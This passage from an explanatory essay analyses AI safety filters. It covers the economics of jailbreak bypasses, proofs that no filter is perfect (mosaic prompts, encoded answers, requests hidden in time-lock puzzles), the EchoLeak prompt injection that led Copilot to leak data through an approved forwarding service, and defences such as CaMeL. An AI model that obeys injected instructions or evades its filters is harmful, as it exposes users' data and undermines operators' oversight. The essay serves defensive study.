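Attackers can also keep bypasses in reserve. Someone who collects five before using any has five days of access in a row against a company that closes each one within 24 hours. Even if the search took 500 hours, the company had no successful attack to notice during that time. A reserve is less useful if one patch closes several bypasses, which is likely when they depend on the same weakness.

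*D* also has to include the time before anyone notices the bypass. If detection takes 60 days and patching takes one more, the system is open 94% of the time when *A* is 100. A company that advertises 24-hour patches may therefore be much closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one.

Each patch also changes how long the attacker's next search takes. After a narrow patch, the attacker may need only ten hours to adjust the old technique. If the next patch then takes 24 hours, the system is open 71% of the time. If a broad patch also blocks related techniques and raises the next search to 300 hours, the system is open 7% of the time. This effect on search time is a stronger reason to train on variants or redesign the filter than patch time is.

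The share of time that a filter can be bypassed also doesn't measure harm, since an attacker who needs only one answer can get it in the first minute.

### Is a higher cost enough?

Companies generally don't promise to stop every attacker. Anthropic describes successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 as "very costly and high-effort to produce", and OpenAI wants attackers to need considerable time and effort. By this standard, a filter can succeed even though experts always get through eventually.

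Good evidence supports the argument. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for only $24 in its weakest subject. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Good safeguards can therefore raise the price at least 45-fold, and most people who attack a chatbot out of curiosity or spite won't spend $14,000 on it.

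A criminal group that expects to earn millions from an attack might pay $14,000 for a jailbreak. Sharing a jailbreak also lowers the price for each user, to $140 if 100 people split it. If one model is expensive to jailbreak, attackers may also switch to a cheaper one.

The UK institute gives a more modest reason to make attacks harder. Developers find cheaper ways to build a model of any given ability every year, so dangerous abilities will sooner or later appear in models without good safeguards. Strong filters on the leading models can delay that point, and the institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders can use the same abilities to fix software or prepare for new threats. In December 2025 the institute put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months.

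On this view, a filter only has to keep an ability away from most attackers for some months, until they could get it elsewhere anyway. That is much easier than blocking them forever, and probably realistic against novices. It is less realistic against experts, who found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours. The delay also helps only if defenders use it, and repairing old software across thousands of hospitals and power companies could easily take longer than eight months.

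### When AI does the searching

All these costs depend on how much skilled human work an attack requires, and AI is taking over that work. In Franco's tests, one model cheaply found ways to bypass another without an expert's help. Anthropic's automated attacker already matches the best human testers.

Suppose better tools halve the time attackers need to find a bypass every six months, and the filter stays the same. After two years, a search that used to take 100 hours would take a little over six. If a company still took 24 hours to patch each bypass, attackers would have a working one 79% of the time instead of 19%. To stay at 19%, the company would have to patch in an hour and a half, which leaves almost no time for people to check what the new rule blocks.

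Companies can use automated attackers too, so it is too pessimistic to assume that the filter stays the same. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak found, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

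Yet the UK institute's experts found other universal jailbreaks for the same model, often within hours. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that its own methods could find, but people using different methods found more. This is the expected result if automated attackers and human experts tend to find different weaknesses. A company therefore can't assume that few weaknesses remain when its own attacker stops finding them.

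Defenders have advantages when both sides automate the search for bypasses. They can search for months before a release, see every score and study the model's internal state, while an outsider has to work through a public service where thousands of blocked requests may lead to a ban. Easy search helps attackers mainly because they can stop at the first bypass that works, while the company has to keep looking for others.

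Nasr and colleagues argue that such costs do not amount to security in the strict sense. Breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has, so cheaper computers make little difference. But a defence that a rented cluster of chips can break in 24 hours works only while the attack costs more than the attacker is willing to pay. The company has to keep measuring that cost with the newest tools, because last year's figure may already be too high.

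## Is there a limit that no filter can pass?

Yes, but the proofs concern only the worst case. Computer scientists have proved that no filter can sort every program by what it does without making mistakes, and that some requests can be hidden from any filter that has far less computing power than the model. These results rule out a perfect filter, but they don't show how many attacks a good filter has to miss.

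### A question no program can always answer

The oldest of these arguments comes from research on computer viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a perfect detector that could always decide correctly whether a program was a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects other programs if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

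Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1936, Alan Turing found the best-known example: whether a given program will ever stop running. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this result to every question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Suppose a program does a calculation and then deletes the user's files. It is harmful only if the calculation ends. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation ends, which Turing proved impossible.

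*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. These models read and write programs, and it is undecidable whether a filter should block a program based on what the program would do. A rule about the form of a text, such as a list of banned words, doesn't have this problem. The furniture shop could enforce its ban on "MAPLE25" perfectly, but the ban didn't cover everything the shop wanted to block.

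*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks even numbers greater than 2 one after another and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To certify this program as safe, a filter would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory. Catching a harmful program is easier than certifying a safe one, because a harmful program will eventually misbehave if it is run for long enough, but running a program for any length of time cannot prove that it never will.

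### How far undecidability reaches

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden answer and lets every permitted one through. The paper proves that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the question "is this answer forbidden?" is decidable. The proof uses the fact that an exact filter would itself be a program that answers this question. When the question is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This holds even if the filter can read the prompt or is itself a language model.

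Real answers have a length limit, however, so there are finitely many of them, and an exact filter could in principle contain a complete list of the forbidden ones. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so such a list could be far too large to store. Similarly, Pérez-Acle proves that if programs have a time limit, a checker can always reach the right verdict, but for some programs it needs about as long as the whole time limit.

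A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them very rarely. Suppose an operator knew which answers people usually get and could list the harmless ones. A filter that allowed only the answers on this list would miss nothing forbidden, and with a long enough list it would hardly ever block a permitted answer. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for any fixed pattern of traffic, although no general method can produce it. Undecidability therefore doesn't imply a minimum error rate in ordinary use. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle comes mainly from programs designed to cause it.

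Attackers do design their requests to cause trouble, so a low average error rate is not enough. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

average loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least damage such an answer does. If one use in 100,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success does at least $10 million of damage, the average loss is at least $1 per use. These figures are invented, but they show why a filter that is almost always right may still not be good enough.

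The theorem also applies more directly to programs than to ordinary prose. Amer and colleagues extend it to harm done by a person who reads the answer, but only if that reader could carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which nobody can do. Undecidability is therefore a better argument that perfect filters are impossible for malicious code than for chemistry instructions.

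### An innocent answer might be a code

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to texts of limited length, so they add an argument that does. Suppose a user gives the model a reversible code for turning one text into another. An encoded forbidden text is as harmful as the original to someone who can decode it, so the filter ought to block both. But for any forbidden text and any permitted text, there is a code that turns the first into the second, so even "The library opens at nine" could be a forbidden text in code. An output filter that doesn't know the user's code would therefore have to block every answer or none.

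This proof is valid, but its standard is too strict to be very useful in practice. An operator wants to block answers that are probably harmful, and has no reason to block a sentence about a library just because some code could make it dangerous. The proof also relies on a code chosen to fit the answer. A real attacker usually has to choose a code before knowing the answer, and the result will often look like gibberish, which a filter can detect.

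### Harmless pieces, forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues call tasks that an attacker splits across separate conversations "mosaic prompts". If the operator permits each piece, a filter that judges one conversation at a time has no grounds to block any of them. This argument doesn't rely on undecidability or a gap in computing power. It applies equally to rules about form, since every piece can obey them.

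In the most extreme case, the filter allows the model only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". Each answer still gives the user one bit of information, so extracting a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 questions. Strictly speaking, only a model that always gives the same answer reveals nothing. But this assumes that no input filter blocks the questions, and a company could easily notice a user who asked 8,000 of them.

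More realistic mosaics require the attacker to know how the pieces fit together. Someone who can arrange letters to spell out a secret already knows it. The method therefore helps experts more than novices, unless the model also supplies the plan for combining the pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues think it sometimes might.

Composition is probably the most serious of these theoretical problems in practice, because it works with plain language and existing models. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences against tasks split across accounts, and none stopped the attacks without blocking too many harmless requests.

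### A request locked behind a calculation

Filters usually have much less computing power than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can be dangerous. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to make but slow to solve.

To make one, a person multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solution is

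*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The maker can take a shortcut by first dividing the exponent 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and keeping only the remainder.

For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. An outsider starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the outsider may need hours and the maker only a moment.

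The theorem for input filters starts from a varied source of harmless prompts, which the filter has to accept. If time-lock puzzles are secure, there is a language model, and a way of writing prompts for it, with two properties:

- The prompts get harmful answers from the model.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof uses the fact that there are many ways to word almost any message. An attacker locks the forbidden request in a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in a prompt's small choices of wording. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these choices from random ones, so it can't tell the prompt from any other. The model in the proof recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and answers the hidden request.

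This model is a mathematical construction, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that no fast input filter can protect every possible model, not that Claude or ChatGPT has this weakness. The result matters most to people who must filter a model they can't inspect, such as an outside regulator. But Ball and colleagues point out that flaws that seemed artificial have led to real attacks before, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), another team inspired by this work got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by exploiting the same gap in computing power.

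"Much faster" is also a demanding condition. If the model takes about *t* steps, the formal theorem covers only filters that take fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover filters that took up to about a million steps, or a millionth of the model's computation. Anthropic's redesigned filters add far more than that, about 1% of the computation needed to run the model. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the conclusion in the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability.

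The preprint also shows that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails unless it can break the encryption. In practice, someone would first have to plant the key in the model, for instance by tampering with its training data.

Ball and colleagues prove that for some models and some kinds of harm, an output filter can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it reads both the prompt and the answer and runs for longer than the model. This is because working out the harm can take more computation than the filter has. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client, where the damage might become clear only after someone carries out the plan.

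They also acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a known chemical weapon are close to this easy case, because a novice has to be able to read and follow them. A well-hidden flaw in a long program is much closer to the hard case.

### A weaker argument from Gödel

NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules, if rich enough, leaves some true statements unprovable.

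The unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is about the length of the shortest program that can print a given prompt. There are only finitely many short programs, so most prompts have no short program that prints them, but a checker can't always prove this for a particular prompt. This doesn't show that the prompt gets past a filter or that the model gives a harmful answer. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to the broader claim that every filter can be bypassed, since no prompt can get past it, although such a filter is useless.

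Based on the proof, NIST recommends continuing to look for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but the tests with adaptive attackers are much better evidence for it than the proof is.

### How antivirus companies live with the same limit

Antivirus companies have faced a similar impossibility result for about 40 years. Cohen argued in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that complete defence was infeasible in large classes of computer systems. Malware writers also learned to change a program's form while keeping its function, for example by compressing or encrypting its code. A signature, a pattern taken from a known sample, may then no longer match the altered program.

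Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review this research and list several other undecidable problems, including detecting whether a program unpacks hidden code as it runs, matching a sample to a template of known malware, and finding behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes a proof that undetectable viruses exist.

Yet virus scanners are useful. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends looking for methods that work well in practice. Scanners compare files with known samples and briefly run suspicious programs in isolation, though they make some mistakes. Criminals tend to send similar malware to many victims, so a sample from one can help protect the rest. A company can block a widely shared jailbreak in much the same way, but it has no sample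 of a jailbreak that one person invents and keeps secret.

Mistakes are also harder to undo with language models than with computer viruses. Cohen considered curing infected computers because preventing infection might not be feasible, but nobody can make a person forget instructions they have read. The antivirus approach is therefore reasonable for common misuse but much less reassuring when a single answer could cause a disaster.

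### What it costs to escape the proofs

An operator can avoid some of these limits by changing what the filter has to do, most simply by guarding only a few subjects. A filter for chemical weapons doesn't have to judge every possible text, and its developers can concentrate their examples and testing on one field. This makes mistakes rarer, but it leaves other subjects unguarded and doesn't address harmless pieces that become dangerous when combined.

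The filter can also refuse anything it can't read, but it would then block harmless encoded data and text in languages it handles badly. Refusing unreadable text works well against visible codes, but it would not stop the hidden requests in Ball and colleagues' proof, because those prompts read like normal text.

Blocking more does not always make a system safer. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter on a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that a defender needs to recognise a vulnerability. They don't claim that any particular filter has done this, but an operator should consider the risk when deciding how strict to make a filter.

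A much stricter option is to allow only approved requests. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant with a fixed list of templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the names, date and time. A classifier picks the template closest to what the user wrote. Staff can check every template in advance, and a program can enforce the list exactly. This suits an assistant with a few routine jobs, but it would remove most of what people want from a general chatbot.

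Using a filter as large as the model closes the gap in computing power, but it could roughly double the cost of each answer if the filter does as much work as the model. Ball and colleagues also ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why the operator would not use it in place of the untrusted model. A reasonable reply to the second question is that judging a request is a narrower job than answering it, so a company can train the filter only to judge and show users only its verdict. The filter may still fail on the same prompts as the model, especially if both had similar training.

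Running the large filter only on requests that a small filter flags as suspicious, as in Anthropic's cascade, saves money. But it partly brings back the gap in computing power, because the large filter never checks the requests that the small one misses.

### Does an exchange classifier escape?

An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, which takes it outside two of the five results.

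| Result | Main assumption | Does it cover an exchange classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | The operator forbids programs by what they do, with no limit on their length or running time | Yes |
| Encoded answers | The filter reads only the answer and doesn't know the code | No, if the conversation reveals the code |
| Composition | The pieces arrive in separate conversations | Yes |
| Hidden requests | The filter reads only the prompt and is much weaker than the model | No |
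| Hidden harm in answers | Recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter has | Yes |

Glukhov and colleagues say that their result about encoded answers doesn't apply to filters that read both the prompt and the answer. An exchange classifier also has an easy way to catch the hidden requests in the cryptographic proof. Although the prompt looks harmless, the model answers the hidden request as it would an open one, so the harm may be plain from the answer. An attacker could try to disguise the answer too, and the classifier would again face the harder problem of detecting hidden harm.

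A filter that a theorem doesn't cover can still fail, and testers did find serious weaknesses in Anthropic's exchange classifier. The probes that Anthropic added later could also fail. Ball and colleagues' conclusion doesn't cover them, because it applies only to filters without access to the model's internals, and probes read the model's internal activations. But nobody has proved that probes catch every harmful request that the model understands.

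## Which rules still hold when text filters fail?

Rules about what a system may do can hold however an attacker words a request, provided the operator has closed the ways around them. For example, the furniture shop could remove the code MAPLE25 from the chatbot's instructions and have the checkout page give the discount to anyone logged in as staff. A riddle then couldn't get the code out of the chatbot, because the chatbot wouldn't have it.

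A filter makes mistakes because it has to classify text by its meaning. A rule about actions can instead use facts that a program can check exactly, such as which address an agent is sending data to, whether it has just read an outside web page, or whether an account belongs to an approved laboratory. Microsoft (2025) calls such rules deterministic defences, because they guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model misbehaves. It calls filters probabilistic, because they only make an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but nobody has found a deterministic way to detect prompt injection, so the company tries to design products in which a successful injection does no harm.

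### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could find the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

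*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences that failed. Microsoft's prompt-injection filter missed the attacker's instructions because they read like ordinary business correspondence. A rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't cover every way of writing a link. Copilot's window could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other sites on request, so an attacker could use it to send data out.

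Microsoft took months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the company tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said the process took five months, partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, which would make the process about four months long. Aim published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft reported that no customers had been affected.

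Closing the route by which data left would have stopped EchoLeak however the email was worded. The list of approved addresses was meant to do this, and it did block direct requests to an attacker's server, but it failed because one approved service could forward requests. Testing 50 approved services for this fault is feasible, unlike testing every possible wording of an email.

Such checks can still miss attacks. In June 2026 Microsoft patched another critical Copilot flaw, found by the security company Varonis. TechRadar reports that this flaw also let an attack bypass the list of approved addresses, this time through Bing, although the victim had to click once.

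### Removing one of three conditions

The software developer Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak an example of a "lethal trifecta", a combination of three conditions that lets an attacker steal data. The system can access private information, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft but makes the system less useful to the user.

| Condition removed | Example of a rule | What the user loses |
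|---|---|---|
| Access to private information | The assistant can't open files labelled confidential | Help with those files |
| Text from strangers | The assistant ignores emails from outside the company | Summaries of customers' emails |
| A way to send data out | The assistant can't contact outside servers | Live web pages and many connected services |

ChatGPT users can now restrict how data leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February and to personal accounts from June. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network while it browses. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, which many people pay for, so OpenAI doesn't recommend it for most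 users.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong and data could leak through connected apps.

It is also hard to be sure that every route is closed, because almost any visible action can carry information. Microsoft points out that an injected instruction could leak one bit by controlling whether an agent uses a tool, if the attacker can see the effect. For this reason, OpenAI advises administrators to let apps make changes only when they are confident that no attacker could see the results.

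When an agent needs a risky tool, the operator can require a person's approval. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for instance, but the user has to send it. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft calls approval the last line of defence, and also recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and removing each one after use. Approval works well for a few important actions, but if an agent asks 50 times a day, many users will probably stop reading what they approve.

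### Separating instructions from data

A more flexible design lets an agent use outside data without taking instructions from it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, building on an earlier idea of Willison's. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the agent's steps. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to Julie.

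1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. The interpreter runs the program and opens the notes, but doesn't show them to the planning model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter checks the operator's security rules and sends the email.

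If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may write an odd summary. But the program has no step that emails a stranger, and the quarantined model can't add one.

An attacker might still change a detail within an existing step. If the user asks the agent to email everyone listed in the notes, the attacker could add an address to the list. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The interpreter can then block the email because the new address belongs to someone who isn't allowed to read the notes.

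### What the separation costs

The planning model has to write the whole program without having read the data, so it can't handle a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", where the necessary steps are in the email. It also needs the format of each tool's results in advance.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in its original test while completing a comparable share of tasks. In later tests, CaMeL reduced task completion more. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave five models 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this loss may continue to shrink.

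*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design to CaMeL, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have lowered its score.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way, because the plan has to allow for everything that might appear. The plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for the office tasks in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but could steer the agent into a branch that suited the attacker, for example with a fake button. Foerster and colleagues expect defences against this to be probabilistic, because a click has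 no fixed meaning that an exact rule could check.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the contents as data. But the coordinator summarized the data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

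The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately. In their tests, prompt injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The tests used fixed attacks, so the results would be weak evidence if CaMeL were a filter. The case for CaMeL is stronger because its guarantee follows from its design, but that guarantee covers only the routes the design controls.

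### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it can't help when the user tries to misuse the model. The operator can't block the flow of data either, because the answer has to reach the user. But operators can still set rules about who may use a capability, how much they may use it, and what happens after repeated attempts at misuse.

The most exact of these rules reserves sensitive work for approved users. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block tasks it calls "high-risk dual use", including testing a network by breaking into it. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day, and that only the person's identity and authorisation separate it from crime. It expects to keep blocking these tasks until it can better limit them to people it trusts. A program can easily check whether an account is on an approved list, but deciding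 who belongs on the list is difficult, and an approved user may still be dishonest or have their account stolen.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, slow the search for a bypass. Testers of Anthropic's January 2026 system found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. At 200 queries a day, one account would need 990 days to send that many, but 100 accounts would need about ten. Rate limits therefore work much better when new accounts are hard to open. A low limit would also block a programmer whose agent sends thousands of harmless requests, so an operator might count only the requests that its filters flag.

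An operator can also ban accounts, but should look for a pattern first because most blocks on a large service affect harmless users. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of harmless messages at random. Of a million users who each send 1,000 harmless messages a month, about 170 would get five or more false blocks. In practice, mistakes fall more heavily on some users. If the filter blocks 2% of a toxicologist's 1,000 harmless messages, that's about 20 false blocks a month. Repeated blocks are a better reason to ask for proof of a profession than to ban someone automatically.

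In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, an imaginary developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. Staff review the worst cases in the logs and may report the user to the police. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return. Reviewing logs may stop a user from getting more answers, though it can't take back those already given.

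The developer's scheme for rewarding reports and buying jailbreaks has to cover expensive jailbreaks, because Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 below $14,000, about half that limit.

### How much does another layer help?

Companies usually combine several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same attacks, both miss 10% and the extra filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

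share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that the two filters miss, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each filter misses 10%, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, or 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different layers miss the same actions, using 560 that an agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a company's live database. Some layers were language models that judged each proposed action, and another was a set of 174 text patterns for detecting dangerous commands.

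| Pair of layers | Missed by each | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models' mistakes were about midway between independent and completely overlapping. The models may have similar blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any model to judge. Yang's data don't show which, since difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how that share is measured. The text patterns made different mistakes from the language model, so that pair worked almost as well as independent layers.

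A layer's own score is therefore a poor measure of how much it adds to a combined defence. When Yang added more text patterns, the share of dangerous actions they missed fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count. But every group of three language models also caught the extra actions, so the combined defence did not improve.

Nobody was trying to evade the layers in this test. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set drawn from areas they weren't designed for.

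Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards' mistakes were not independent, largely because some harmful requests were easier than others to get past any safeguard. With all seven in place, more attacks succeeded than predicted from each safeguard's separate results, and the system refused 83% of harmless test requests instead of the predicted 60%. One filter provided most of the protection, cutting the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of another kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite STACK, a 2025 study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

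Two similar filters therefore protect much less than the 1% figure suggests, and an operator should test the complete system against people who are trying to break it. Different kinds of layers work better, but multiplying their miss rates is still misleading when one of them is an exact rule, because a rule that restricts where data can go either stops every wording or has a gap that an attacker can use every time. EchoLeak got past three quite different defences because the researchers had time to find a gap in each.

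### Adding up the time

Clymer and colleagues avoid multiplying miss rates by measuring how much time the safeguards add to an attack. Their developer estimates the yearly risk as

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages this chance over all attackers. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system.

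Safeguards enter the calculation through *p*(*t*), because evading them adds to the time an attacker needs to make the same progress. In the invented example below, an attack requires answers to 60 questions and an attacker can use three answers a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. Filters add 10 days of searching for jailbreaks. Bans and identity checks add another 30 days of obtaining new accounts. There are 100 attempts a year, and one in ten attackers who finish succeeds. Without the AI system, there would be 0.3 successful attacks a year.

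| Safeguards | Time needed | Attackers who keep going | Successes a year | Added by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 40 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Filters | 30 days | 25 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Filters, bans and identity checks | 60 days | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this example, the filters alone leave more than half of the added risk, while the combination removes about 95% of it. Bans work only if something detects the attempts, so part of their benefit depends on the filters.

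The developer can measure the parts separately. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, because real bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. A different team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use.

The complete argument has four main claims:

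- The AI system can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The tests and the model overestimate the risk.
- The developer will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes the agreed limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the system is in use.

Daily patching supports the argument by limiting how many answers an attacker gets from each jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues admit that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and that experts have to estimate many of its numbers. The model is still more useful than a success rate alone, because to use it the developer has to state who the attackers are, how long they will persist and how much help they need.

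The first claim is much harder to defend for cyberattacks than for a biological weapon that takes months to make. Cyberattacks can take many routes, skilled criminals can benefit as well as novices, and a few answers may be enough. The last claim can fail simply because a classifier isn't running, as happened when Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on its contractors' conversations. Estimates of how long it takes to evade a classifier don't apply to those conversations.
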